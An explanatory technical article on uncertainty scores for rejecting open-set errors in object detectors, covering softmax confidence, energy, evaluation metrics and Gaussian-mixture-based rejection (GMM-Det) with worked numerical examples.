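# Uncertainty for rejecting open-set errors in object detectors

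## What a detector outputs and what counts as an open-set error

Object detection is the computer-vision task of finding the objects in an image and naming the class of each. A detector returns a list of detections, each consisting of a rectangle around an object (a bounding box), a class label such as "car" or "dog", and a confidence between 0 and 1. Developers train a detector on photographs in which annotators have drawn boxes around the objects from a fixed list of classes, called the known classes. An object of any other class is an unknown object for that detector.

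A detector has no label for an unknown object. Ideally it returns nothing for that object, but often it returns a box labelled as a known class, which is an open-set error. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical example in which a detector trained without sheep labelled sheep as cow and horse, with confidences of 98%, 93% and 90%. A system that relied on confidence alone would accept all three boxes.

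One remedy is to keep the detector and compute an extra score for each detection, designed to be low when the object is unknown. Detections that score below a rejection threshold count as unknown objects. Most such scores use values the detector already computes when it predicts boxes from an image.

### From image to labelled boxes

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced a two-stage detector. For a photograph of 1000 by 600 pixels, a stack of convolutional layers, called the backbone, produces a coarse grid of about 60 by 40 positions, with a long vector of activations at each. A small network slides over this grid and uses nine reference boxes, or anchors, at every position, in three sizes and three shapes. That makes roughly 20,000 anchors for the whole image. For each anchor, the network outputs a correction to the box and an "objectness" score, which rates how likely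 the box is to hold an object rather than background. Many of the resulting boxes overlap, so the detector deletes those that largely coincide with a higher-scoring one. About 2,000 remain, and up to 300 of the highest-scoring go on to the second stage as proposals.

Girshick (2015), in *Fast R-CNN*, had already designed that second stage. It lays a small grid, for example 7 by 7 cells, over the part of the backbone's output that a proposal covers and keeps the largest activation in each cell. Every proposal, whatever its size, thus yields an array of the same shape. Further layers turn this array into the box's features, and a last layer turns the features into logits: one raw score for each of the K known classes and one for a catch-all background class. The softmax function converts logits into confidences that sum to 1:

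p_k = exp(l_k) / Σ_j exp(l_j)

If only three classes existed, logits of 6 for cow, 3 for horse and 2 for background would give confidences of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02.

Two filters produce the final list. The first removes detections below a confidence threshold. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues note in *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) that developers usually pick the threshold that gives the best accuracy on test images of known classes, so unknown objects don't affect the choice. The second filter, non-maximum suppression, removes duplicates by keeping only the most confident box among heavily overlapping boxes with the same label. Since Girshick's detector does this separately for each class, it can output both a cow box and a horse box for the same sheep.

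The background output gives limited protection against open-set errors. *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, 2020), the first formal study of open-set detection, observes that detectors of this type read each class confidence separately, without checking whether background scored higher. A box with 0.6 for background and 0.35 for cow would still pass a threshold of 0.3 as a cow.

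*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced RetinaNet, a one-stage detector that drops the proposal stage and scores about 100,000 anchors directly. RetinaNet passes each class logit l through its own sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−l)), so the confidences need not sum to 1 and there is no background output. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a transformer detector that turns each of a fixed set of learned queries into one box or a "no object" output. DETR needs no duplicate removal because training pairs every annotated object with exactly one query.

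### Matching boxes to objects

Evaluators decide whether a detector has found an object by comparing its predicted box with the box an annotator drew. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. Shifting one of two identical boxes sideways by a third of its width lowers the IoU to 0.5, a common minimum for a match.

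A detection of a known object is correct if its box overlaps the annotated box enough and its label is right. Lowering the confidence threshold usually finds more of the annotated objects (higher recall) but lets in more wrong boxes (lower precision). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall for one class, and mean average precision (mAP) is its mean over the known classes. Some papers compute mAP with a single minimum IoU of 0.5. The usual mAP for COCO, a dataset described below, averages over 0.5 and several stricter minimums, so the two kinds of mAP are not comparable.

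An open-set error is a false positive, so it lowers precision, and therefore mAP, as much as a box on a bare wall does. Dhamija and colleagues argue that standard evaluations, which do not separate these two kinds of error, overestimate how well detectors will do in the real world.

Four datasets supply nearly all the images in this field:

- Pascal VOC has 20 everyday classes, and its 2007 edition holds about 5,000 images for training and validation and another 5,000 for testing.
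- COCO has 80 classes, VOC's 20 and 60 more, with 118,000 training images and 5,000 validation images in the 2017 edition.
- OpenImages has 1.9 million images and arranges its classes in a hierarchy.
- BDD100K consists of road scenes.

Montoya and colleagues examine a benchmark in which detectors are trained on VOC or BDD100K and tested on unknown objects from subsets of COCO and OpenImages.

### Known classes, known unknowns and unknown unknowns

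Miller and colleagues divide unknown objects by whether they appear in the training images. Known unknowns are classes that appear there without a label or with the label "background", and the detector is trained to ignore them. Unknown unknowns do not appear in the training images, so the detector has had no chance to learn to ignore them. Miller and colleagues reserve the term "open-set error" for detections of unknown unknowns. The earlier *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) defines known unknowns slightly more narrowly, as "labeled negative examples".

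How thoroughly a detector learns to ignore an unlabelled object depends on how its training selects background examples. Suppose a training image contains a lamp, and "lamp" is not one of the labelled classes. RetinaNet treats every anchor that overlaps all annotated boxes by less than 0.4 as background, so the lamp serves as a negative example wherever it is. Girshick's second stage takes its background examples only from proposals whose best overlap with an annotated box is between 0.1 and 0.5, so the lamp may become a negative example if it is next to an annotated chair but not if it is alone in a corner. The proposal network of Faster R-CNN can still sample the isolated lamp as background, but it draws only 256 anchors per image. "Known unknown" therefore covers both objects that a detector was often trained to treat as background and objects that were rarely used in its training.

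The most common experimental set-up makes the distinction even less clear. Researchers train on VOC's 20 classes and treat COCO's other 60 as unknown. Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open-set object detection* that a considerable number of VOC's training images contain unlabelled objects from those 60 classes. They separate an "unlabelled" scenario, which includes the VOC–COCO set-up, from an "unseen" one, in which the unknown objects are new to the detector. They consider the unseen scenario more realistic, and give the example of an electric scooter that appears in none of the images used to train a car's detector.

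Miller and colleagues get unseen objects by splitting a single dataset. For VOC, they keep the first 15 classes as known and hold out the other 5, and for COCO, they keep 50 and hold out 30. They then delete every training image that contains a held-out class and test on the original test images, where the held-out objects are still labelled. This shrinks the training set and can leave few examples of a known class that often shares images with a held-out one. For example, holding out "person" would remove most pictures of handbags.

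### Cases at the boundary

Whether calling a sheep a cow is an open-set error depends on the detector's training classes. Pascal VOC labels sheep, so a detector trained on all 20 classes would be making a closed-set error, a confusion between two known classes. Miller and colleagues hold out five classes, including sheep. For a detector trained on the other 15, the same box with the same label is an open-set error.

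Miller and colleagues count a box on empty background as a closed-set error because there is no unknown object to localise. They also count duplicates and confusions between known classes as closed-set errors. Dhamija and colleagues show an example of a background error, in which a detector labelled plain scenery as a train with confidence 0.86. The minimum IoU of 0.5 means that a box labelled "cow" that overlaps a held-out sheep with an IoU of 0.45 also counts as a closed-set error, though this classification is less natural.

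Papers disagree about whether an error counts as open-set when objects of the same class appeared unlabelled in the training images. Suppose a detector trained on VOC labels a lamp as a bottle, and its training images contained unlabelled lamps. Miller and colleagues call this a closed-set error, because the detector had the chance to learn that lamps are background. A VOC–COCO evaluation counts an object that appeared unlabelled in training as unknown if it belongs to one of the 60 COCO classes that are not in VOC. The distinction makes no difference for a robot about to grasp the lamp, but it matters for comparing methods, because a score may be good at rejecting objects that training had already pushed towards background and do worse on new ones.

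Evaluators also have to decide what counts as an object. *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* (2022) gives the example of a car's tyres, which have no agreed status as objects or parts, and Ammar and colleagues raise the same doubt about trees, buildings and clothes. In practice, most evaluations count an unknown object only if an annotator has labelled it. They therefore count a detection on an unlabelled object as a closed-set error, even if the object really is unknown.

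Snow and rain can also cause errors by making known objects look unlike those in the training data. Dhamija and colleagues call such objects "unknown knowns". If a detector labels a snow-covered car as a boat, the error is closed-set because car is one of the detector's classes. If it labels the car correctly but the rejection score is so low that the system discards the detection, the rejection is a false alarm. A score that responds to anything unusual will therefore reject some false detections of unknown objects, such as sheep, but also some correct detections of snow-covered cars.

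Sometimes the detector returns no box for an unknown object. A rejection score cannot help with these ignored objects because there is no detection to score. Ammar and colleagues therefore distinguish methods that only sort existing detections into known and unknown from methods that also try to localise every unknown object. They reserve the name "open-set object detection" for the second group, but many papers use it for both.

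### Two kinds of uncertainty

Different things would have helped the detector with the snow-covered car and the sheep. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or randomness in the data, such as sensor noise or an object half hidden behind another. If fog has erased the difference between a cow and a horse in a photograph, more training images will not restore it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. A sheep may be clear in the image, and training on labelled sheep would remove the problem. Snow can cause both kinds of uncertainty, since it hides parts of the car and may be rare in the training data.

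Open-set errors call for a measure of epistemic uncertainty, and rejection methods differ largely in how they try to get one. Low confidence alone does not show whether the uncertainty is epistemic, because a blurred cow can lead to low confidence as easily as an unknown animal can.

### Measuring a rejection score

Suppose ten detections from a detector trained on the 15 VOC classes each have a rejection score. The numbers are invented, and a higher score means the object is more likely to belong to a known class.

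| Score | Label given | Actual object | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | person | person | correct |
| 0.98 | cow | sheep | open-set error |
| 0.96 | dog | dog | correct |
| 0.94 | car | car | correct |
| 0.90 | horse | horse | correct |
| 0.85 | chair | sofa | open-set error |
| 0.80 | bicycle | bicycle | correct |
| 0.70 | bus | train | open-set error |
| 0.60 | bottle | bottle | correct |
| 0.40 | bottle | potted plant | open-set error |

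The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct detections that score above the rejection threshold. The open-set error rate (OSR) is the share of open-set errors that score above it. A threshold of 0.75 keeps five of the six correct detections, for a TPR of 83%, and two of the four open-set errors, for an OSR of 50%. The sixth correct detection, the bottle at 0.60, is rejected as a false alarm. Raising the threshold to 0.88 halves the OSR to 25% but reduces the TPR to 67%.

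AUROC, the area under the curve of TPR against OSR, summarises all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a random correct detection scores higher than a random open-set error. Six correct detections and four errors make 24 pairs. The person scores higher than all four errors; the dog, the car and the horse each score higher than three, the bicycle higher than two, and the bottle higher than one. The correct detection therefore scores higher in 16 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. A random score would give 0.5 and a perfect score would give 1.

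But an application runs at one threshold, so papers also report single points on the curve. FPR95 is the share of open-set errors accepted when the threshold keeps 95% of correct detections. With only six correct detections, 95% means all of them, so the threshold must drop below 0.60. Three of the four errors are then accepted, which gives an FPR95 of 75%. Miller and colleagues instead fix the OSR at 5%, 10% or 20% and report the TPR, because safety-critical uses need few open-set errors. In the example, an OSR of 5% means rejecting all four errors. A single sheep mislabelled with high confidence forces the threshold up to 0.98, where the person is the only correct detection kept and the TPR is 17%.

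Neither rate includes closed-set errors, so the box on plain scenery could score 0.99 without changing any of these figures. The rates also don't show how many open-set errors a detector makes before any are rejected. Keeping 10% of 1,000 errors leaves 100 wrong boxes, while keeping half of 20 leaves 10. Miller and colleagues therefore report absolute counts as well. Papers also differ on which detections they count as errors and which as correct. The benchmark that Montoya and colleagues criticise counts every detection on the images set aside for unknown objects as an error to reject, whether or not the box contains an unknown object, and every detection on the known-class test images as correct.

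The meaning of "false positive" varies between metrics. In ordinary detection it means any wrong box, open-set or closed-set. In FPR95 as defined here, it means an unknown object that the threshold wrongly accepts as known. Other metrics, such as the precision of "unknown" labels, treat unknown objects as the positive class, so a false positive can be the opposite error, such as a known car that the system reports as unknown. Even specialists confuse the two errors. Ammar and colleagues define the absolute open-set error as a count of unknown objects classified as known, but a few sentences later describe it as concerned with known objects detected as unknown. A low false positive rate may thus mean that few unknown objects are accepted as known or that few known objects are reported as unknown, depending on the paper's definition.

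## Why softmax confidence often fails to expose unknown objects

Rejecting open-set errors with a confidence threshold takes the least extra computation, because the detector already computes the confidence. This removes some errors, but a threshold high enough to reject a sheep labelled "cow" with 98% confidence would also reject many real cows.

The usual explanation is that softmax discards part of the information in the logits, that training does not push a detector to assign low confidence to objects missing from its training data, and that the features separating known classes also respond to unknown objects that resemble known ones. Each claim is partly true, but they account for different errors.

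### What softmax discards

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same number c to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(c), and that factor cancels. The logits (8, 3, 1) and (2, −3, −5) differ by 6 in every position, so both give the top class a confidence of 0.99. The larger logits in the first case may reflect much stronger evidence for that class, but softmax removes this difference.

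Researchers compute several rejection scores from the logits:

- Maximum softmax probability is the largest of the class confidences p_k, which is usually the confidence printed next to the box.
- Entropy, −Σ_k p_k log p_k, measures how widely the confidences spread over the classes. If a detector splits a box evenly between cow and horse, the maximum is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69. If it gives cow 0.5 and ten other classes 0.05 each, the maximum is still 0.5 but the entropy is 1.84.
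- The energy score, −log Σ_k exp(l_k), uses the logits directly. Large positive logits give a low energy, so a high energy suggests an unknown object.

Maximum softmax probability and entropy both start from the softmax confidences, so neither can separate the two sets of logits above. Energy can, and so can a sigmoid:

| Score | Logits (8, 3, 1) | Logits (2, −3, −5) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.99 | 0.99 |
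| Entropy | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Energy | −8.0 | −2.0 |
| Largest sigmoid confidence | 0.9997 | 0.88 |

Energy equals the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability minus the largest logit. When the confidence is close to 1, its logarithm is close to 0, so the energy is almost exactly the negative of the largest logit. For confident detections, which are the ones that matter here, energy therefore ranks boxes by the largest logit, a value that softmax cancels out.

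Energy may not reveal unknown objects reliably. The standard training loss for a softmax detector depends on the softmax confidences, so adding the same amount to all of a box's logits changes its energy but not the loss. Training can make a cow's confidence high by raising the cow logit or by lowering all the others. Energy therefore helps only if known objects usually end up with larger logits than unknown ones, and only experiments can establish that.

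Joseph (2021), in *Towards Open World Object Detection*, used energy in a detector by fitting one distribution to the energies of known objects and another to those of unknown objects. Han, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection*, argue that this requires examples of unknown classes, which an open-set detector is not supposed to have.

Detectors with sigmoid outputs also make confident open-set errors, which suggests that the cancellation in softmax is not the main cause. Miller and colleagues found that confidence separated correct detections from open-set errors less well in RetinaNet, which uses sigmoids, than in Faster R-CNN, which uses softmax. The AUROC was 0.818 for RetinaNet and 0.861 for Faster R-CNN on their VOC split, and 0.839 and 0.876 on their COCO split. The two detectors differ in other ways too, so the comparison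 doesn't prove that sigmoids are worse, but it does show that removing the normalisation is not enough to prevent these errors.

Entropy did not help every detector. On the COCO split, it raised Faster R-CNN's AUROC from 0.876 to 0.903 but lowered RetinaNet's from 0.839 to 0.801. One possible reason is that entropy is designed for confidences that sum to 1, and RetinaNet's do not.

### What training rewards

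For a box with a known label, the usual classification loss is −log p, where p is the confidence in the correct class. The loss is 0.51 at a confidence of 0.60 and 0.01 at 0.99, so training keeps pushing the confidence up. For boxes without an object, training pushes the confidence in every object class down. If the training images contain no sheep, the loss doesn't depend on how the detector responds to sheep. The detector would have the same training loss whether it would call every sheep a cow with 98% confidence or ignore them all.

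Many papers make the stronger claim that the network has to choose one of the known classes. Bendale and Boult made this argument for image classifiers in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, and *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* extends it to detectors. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) likewise argue in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* that a thresholded softmax cannot, by construction, return "none of the known classes".

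A softmax classifier whose outputs are all known classes must divide its confidence among them, whatever the image contains. Detectors need not do this. Faster R-CNN can put most of the probability on background, and RetinaNet can give every class a low confidence. They can still label an unknown object, such as a sheep, as a cow, because nothing in their training prevents it.

### What a background class and calibration can repair

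A background class lowers the confidence of the other classes when its own logit rises. In the earlier example, logits of 6 for cow, 3 for horse and 2 for background gave cow a confidence of 0.94. If the background logit rose to 7, the cow confidence would fall to 0.27, low enough for many thresholds to remove the box. A sheep would raise the background logit this much only if it had enough in common with the background examples from training.

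Dhamija and colleagues point out that no dataset can include samples from every class a detector should reject, because such classes are unlimited in number. Dhamija (2019) concludes in *Improving Deep Network Robustness to Unknown Inputs with Objectosphere* that a background class helps but is generally not enough for classes absent from training. Joseph adds that detectors still label unknown objects as known ones, even though unlabelled objects in the training images serve as extra background examples.

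Detectors compare each class's score with a fixed threshold instead of discarding every box for which background scores highest. That stricter rule would discard many correct detections because, according to Dhamija and colleagues, background often scores higher than the correct class even when the box contains a known object.

Calibration addresses a different fault. A detector is calibrated if its confidences match its success rate, so that about 90% of its detections with confidence 0.9 are correct. Neural networks are often overconfident even on known classes, and developers can correct this by dividing all logits by a constant T, called the temperature, before softmax. With T = 2, the top confidence for the logits (8, 3, 1) drops from 0.99 to 0.90. The top confidence for (2, −3, −5) also drops from 0.99 to 0.90, so calibration lowers both boxes' confidence without separating them.

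AUROC, TPR and OSR depend on how a score ranks the detections. Calibration that applies an increasing function to every confidence preserves this ranking, so the same pairs of TPR and OSR values can be reached by adjusting the threshold. Temperature scaling can change the ranking slightly when there are more than two classes, because its effect on a confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is spread across the other classes. But it can't restore the common level of the logits, which softmax cancels.

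Calibration also holds only for the mixture of objects on which developers measured it. Suppose 100 detections have a confidence of 0.9 and 90 of them are correct. If the detector moves to a place with many unknown objects and makes another 50 detections at the same confidence, all of them open-set errors, the share of correct detections falls from 90% to 60%. Calibration on known classes makes the confidence more useful for choosing between those classes, such as cow and horse, but it doesn't guarantee that the confidence is reliable for an object from an unknown class, such as a sheep.

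### Objects far from the training data and objects close to it

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) is often cited to explain overconfidence. It proves that a large family of networks gives one class a probability close to 1 when an input is far enough from the training data. ReLU is a common activation function that keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

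The proof multiplies an input x by a growing factor α. There are finitely many regions and each is convex, so αx eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From then on, every logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. One logit almost always has the highest rate, so its lead over the others grows without limit and its softmax confidence approaches 1. For example, if two logits grow at rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the leading class has a confidence of 0.88 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 50. The theorem requires only that no two logits have identical slopes in the region, which is nearly always true of a normally trained network.

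Hein and colleagues tested this by scaling up the pixel values of random noise images until a classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a classifier trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Most of the scaled inputs were not valid images because their pixel values exceeded the permitted range. But when they cut the values back to that range, the classifiers were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the inputs.

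However, the theorem has little to do with the typical open-set error. Han and colleagues show Faster R-CNN, trained on VOC, labelling a zebra as a horse with high confidence. A photograph of a zebra has ordinary pixel values and looks much like the horses in the training set, so the detector can make this mistake without extrapolating far.

A better explanation is that the last layer can ignore features that distinguish an unknown object from a known one. This layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the box's features. To separate horses from cows, cars and the other VOC classes, a detector can rely on the shape of the head, the legs and the mane, which zebras also have, and may not need stripes. Suppose one feature measures a horse-like body, another measures stripes, and the stripe feature has zero weight in every logit. A horse with features (2, 0) and a zebra with features (2,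 5) then get identical logits, and therefore the same softmax confidence, entropy and energy. Only a score that uses the features themselves could tell them apart.

Hein and colleagues showed that reducing a classifier's confidence far from its training data need not reduce it on unknown classes close to that data. They trained their CIFAR-10 classifier to give equal confidence to all classes on noise images. Its mean confidence on noise fell from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest value possible with ten classes, and the AUROC for telling noise from CIFAR-10 rose from 0.827 to 1.000. On CIFAR-100, which consists of similar small photographs of other classes, mean confidence fell only from 0.764 to 0.761, and the AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.850.

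Similarity does not explain every confident error, though. The MNIST classifier's mean confidence fell as the images became less like its training digits, from 0.82 on handwritten letters to 0.65 on pictures of clothes and 0.49 on grey photographs. But before the extra training, the CIFAR-10 classifier was more confident on house numbers (0.80) and noise (0.83) than on the photographs of CIFAR-100 (0.76), which resemble its training images far more.

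Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks avoid the problem far from the training data. In these networks, each class score is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, the bumps shrink towards zero, so every class score approaches zero and each of K classes gets a confidence of about 1/K. A zebra that lies close to the training horses would still fall within their bumps. Measuring distance from the training data therefore helps reject the zebra only if the distance is based on features that differ between zebras and horses.

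### How three detector designs respond to unknown objects

Dhamija and colleagues studied in 2020 whether the form of a detector's output affects its open-set errors. They compared Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet with YOLOv2, a one-stage detector that gives each box an objectness score before it scores the classes. They left out an older design, a softmax over known classes alone, because developers had abandoned it for producing too many false detections.

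The detectors were trained on the 20 VOC classes and then run on images with objects of other classes. In photographs that included elephants, clocks, scissors and wrenches, Faster R-CNN reported a cow with 0.96 confidence and a horse with 0.93, and RetinaNet reported a cow with 0.77. YOLOv2's objectness score did little to prevent such errors. Its developers had described the score as the probability that a box contains one of the known objects, but Dhamija and colleagues found that it was also high for many unknown ones. They argue that it measures whether a box contains an object of any kind.

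To compare the detectors, the study introduced a metric called wilderness impact. *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (2022) gives the definition:

wilderness impact = (precision on known objects alone / precision with unknown objects included) − 1

For a detector that has no "unknown" label, the wilderness impact equals the number of open-set errors divided by the number of all other detections. With 80 correct detections, 20 closed-set errors and 10 open-set errors, the wilderness impact is 0.1, and counting the open-set errors lowers precision from 80/100 to 80/110. Later papers usually calculate the wilderness impact at the confidence threshold where the detector finds 80% of the known objects, so that a detector can't score well merely by returning few boxes.

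According to Han and colleagues' summary of the results, the design with a background class handled unknown objects better than the other two. Miller and colleagues' AUROC figures for Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet support this. A background class therefore appears useful, though it leaves many errors.

Han and colleagues later measured how much those errors lower mAP in a similar set-up. Their Faster R-CNN had a mAP of 80.1 on the VOC test images. The mAP fell to 78.0 when they added half as many COCO images of other classes, to 74.5 with equally many, and to 63.9 with four times as many. The detector and the known objects were the same throughout, so a single mAP figure is a poor guide to precision where unknown objects are common.

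### The case for confidence

Confidence carries some information about unknown objects. Miller and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.876 for Faster R-CNN on their COCO split, which means that a correct detection gets higher confidence than an open-set error in about 88% of pairs. Confidence does much worse when an application can tolerate only a few open-set errors, because some open-set errors are at the very top of the confidence scale.

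Hein and colleagues' normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier shows the same pattern. Its mean confidence was 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.76 on CIFAR-100 images, but a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 72% of the CIFAR-100 images.

Raising the confidence threshold slightly can remove many open-set errors. Detectors in research often return every box with a confidence above 0.05. When Han and colleagues raised this threshold to 0.1, the number of open-set errors made by Faster R-CNN fell from 25,472 to 19,566 on a test set with objects from the 60 COCO classes outside VOC, while mAP on known classes fell only from 55.8 to 55.3. Three detectors designed to handle unknown objects made between 21,300 and 22,000 errors at the lower threshold, more than Faster R-CNN made at 0.1. Error counts alone can therefore make a new method look better when a higher threshold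 would have given the same gain. Wilderness impact was almost the same at both thresholds, which suggests that the change removed mostly low-confidence boxes and left the dangerous errors in place.

A selection effect also makes confidence look worse than it is. Montoya and colleagues describe how the detector's ordinary confidence threshold causes it to ignore unknown objects with low scores. The open-set errors left for a rejection score to catch are therefore only those that scored above the threshold.

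Some researchers go further and argue that better classifiers will solve much of the problem. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, defend softmax confidence as a partial measure of epistemic uncertainty. Vaze and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that image classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes tend to reject unknown ones better. This is plausible if the accuracy comes from richer features. A network that must tell horses from donkeys needs finer distinctions than one that must tell horses from cars, and some of those distinctions may also distinguish zebras from both.

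The evidence from detectors is weaker. In the experiments of Miller and colleagues, RetinaNet had a higher mAP than Faster R-CNN on known classes (76.4 against 74.1 on VOC and 55.0 against 52.3 on COCO), but its confidence was worse at exposing open-set errors on both datasets. Han and colleagues' detector, OpenDet, matched the mAP of their Faster R-CNN on VOC (80.0 against 80.1) but made 28% fewer open-set errors on the 60-class test set. These comparisons show that design and training can matter more than a few points of mAP, but they do not rule out a link between accuracy and rejection among detectors of the same design.

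Newer detectors still have this problem. *From COCO to COCO-FP* (2024) added ImageNet images of objects outside COCO's 80 classes to the COCO validation set. The mAP of YOLOv9-E, at a minimum IoU of 0.5, fell from 72.8 to 65.7. This shows that a detector can score high on COCO and still produce false detections of other objects. It doesn't directly test whether accurate detectors reject unknown objects better than inaccurate ones, which would require comparing many detectors of varying accuracy.

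*Beyond Known Objects* (2026) still relies on class confidence for part of the decision, but adds a small network that scores whether a box contains any object. It treats boxes with high class confidence as known objects, boxes with low confidence but high objectness as unknown objects, and the rest as background. This can recover unknown objects that a confidence threshold would have hidden. However, a zebra labelled "horse" with high confidence would still count as a known object, whatever its objectness score.

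## How Gaussian mixture models flag unknown objects

A box's logits for the K known classes are the coordinates of a point in K-dimensional space. GMM-Det, which Miller and colleagues published in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in 2022, rejects open-set errors using the position of this point and not only the differences between the logits. It estimates where the logits of correctly detected known objects usually lie and rejects a detection whose logits lie where such objects are rare.

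The estimate is a Gaussian mixture model. A Gaussian is a bell-shaped probability density whose mean μ gives its centre and whose covariance matrix Σ gives its width in each direction. A mixture is a weighted sum of several Gaussians, called components, so it can describe points that form several clumps. GMM-Det fits a separate mixture to each known class. It also adds a term to the detector's training loss that makes each class's logits easier to describe with a few Gaussians.

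### Pulling logits towards fixed centres

The usual classification loss sets no target values for the logits. Miller and colleagues therefore give each class a centre in logit space. The centre has the value α in the dimension of its own class and −α in every other dimension:

c_1 = (α, −α, …, −α), c_2 = (−α, α, …, −α), …, c_K = (−α, −α, …, α)

The centres do not move during training. For an object of known class y with logits l, the anchor loss is the Euclidean distance from the logits to the centre of that class:

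L_A(l, y) = ‖l − c_y‖

Training minimises a weighted sum of this distance and the detector's own classification loss:

L(l, y) = L_cls(l, y) + λ L_A(l, y)

L_cls can be Faster R-CNN's cross-entropy loss or RetinaNet's focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that gives less weight to easy boxes. Miller and colleagues recommend starting with λ = 0.1 and lowering it if mAP on validation images is worse than expected. They chose 0.1 for VOC and 0.05 for COCO.

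Suppose a detector is trained on only two classes, cow and horse. With α = 5, the cow centre is (5, −5) and the horse centre is (−5, 5). The table gives the losses for three detections of real cows, with λ = 0.1.

| Logits | Cow confidence | Cross-entropy | Distance to cow centre | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4.5, −4.2) | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 0.94 | 0.095 |
| (2, −4) | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 3.16 | 0.319 |
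| (9, −1) | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 5.66 | 0.566 |

Cross-entropy is lowest for (9, −1), which is farthest from the centre. The combined loss is lowest for (4.5, −4.2), which is nearest.

The anchor loss has a gradient of the same size at any distance because it uses the distance itself and not its square. The cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the confidence approaches 1. With two classes and λ = 0.1, the cross-entropy gradient is larger until the confidence reaches about 0.93, after which the anchor loss gradient is larger. Cross-entropy is therefore mainly responsible for getting the label right, while the anchor loss largely determines where a box ends up once it is confidently labelled.

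The anchor loss comes from class anchor clustering, which the same researchers published in 2021 for image classifiers. That method assumed one spherical cluster per class and measured uncertainty by an image's distance from the clusters. For detectors, however, Miller and colleagues found that a single spherical Gaussian per class was much worse than a mixture at exposing open-set errors, probably because objects of one class vary in type, viewpoint and size.

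### Fitting one mixture per class

After training, the developer runs the detector on the training images again and collects the logits of its good detections. A detection goes into the cow collection if its box has an IoU of at least 0.6 with an annotated cow and its cow confidence is at least 0.7. When Miller and colleagues tried minimum IoUs from 0.5 to 0.8 and minimum confidences from 0.2 to 0.8, the open-set AUROC varied by only 1%.

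The mixture for class i has M components with weights π_j that sum to 1:

p(l | class i) = Σ_j π_j N(l; μ_j, Σ_j)

Here N is the density of one Gaussian. An algorithm called expectation-maximisation looks for the weights, means and covariances that make the collected logits most probable. It starts from a rough guess and repeats two steps:

- The expectation step divides each logit vector among the components, in proportion to π_j N(l; μ_j, Σ_j).
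- The maximisation step recomputes each component from its shares. The new weight is the component's average share, the new mean is the average of the logit vectors weighted by those shares, and the new covariance is their weighted spread around that mean.

Suppose the cow mixture currently has components at (5, −5) and (2.5, −3.5), with weights 0.7 and 0.3 and the same round shape. The vector (3.75, −4.25) is halfway between them, so 70% of it is assigned to the component at (5, −5) and 30% to the other. The vector (2, −4) is much closer to (2.5, −3.5), so 98% of it is assigned to that component. Repeating the steps never makes the collected logits less probable under the mixture, so the mixture converges. It may converge to a solution that is better only than similar mixtures, and a different starting guess can lead to a different result.

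Expectation-maximisation does not choose the number of components, and the quality of the fit is a poor guide because a larger number can always fit the collected logits at least as well. The best number would separate known objects from unknown ones most clearly, but the developer has no unknown objects to test with. Miller and colleagues instead use known objects that the detector misclassified, such as horses labelled as cows. On validation images, they pick the number of components with the highest AUROC for telling correct classifications from wrong ones. With the anchor loss, five or six components were enough.

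### Scoring a detection

For a new detection, GMM-Det calculates the logarithm of the density under every class's mixture and keeps the highest value:

score(l) = max_i log p(l | class i)

If the score is below the rejection threshold, the logits are unusual for all known classes and the detection counts as an unknown object. The detection is kept if the density for at least one class is high enough.

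That class can differ from the box's label. For example, a box labelled "horse" can pass because its logits lie among those of cows. Miller and colleagues found that between 75% and 97% of detections with such a mismatch were errors. They suggest using the mismatch as an additional reason to reject a box but leave that for future work.

They recommend choosing the threshold on validation images from the environment where the detector will work. If no such images exist, they again use misclassified known objects and set the threshold to accept a chosen share of them.

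### A worked example

Take the cow and horse detector again, and suppose the cow mixture has a single component with mean (5, −5) and unit covariance, which means a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. In two dimensions the log-density is then

log p(l) = −log(2π) − d²/2 ≈ −1.84 − d²/2

where d is the distance from the mean. For the logits (2, −4), d² is 3² + 1² = 10 and the log-density is about −6.8. The horse mixture is too far away to affect any of these detections.

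The last column of the table shows what happens if the cow mixture has a second component at (2.5, −3.5), also with unit covariance, and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3.

| Logits | Cow confidence | Log-density, one component | Log-density, two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4.5, −4.2) | 0.9998 | −2.3 | −2.6 |
| (2, −4) | 0.998 | −6.8 | −3.3 |
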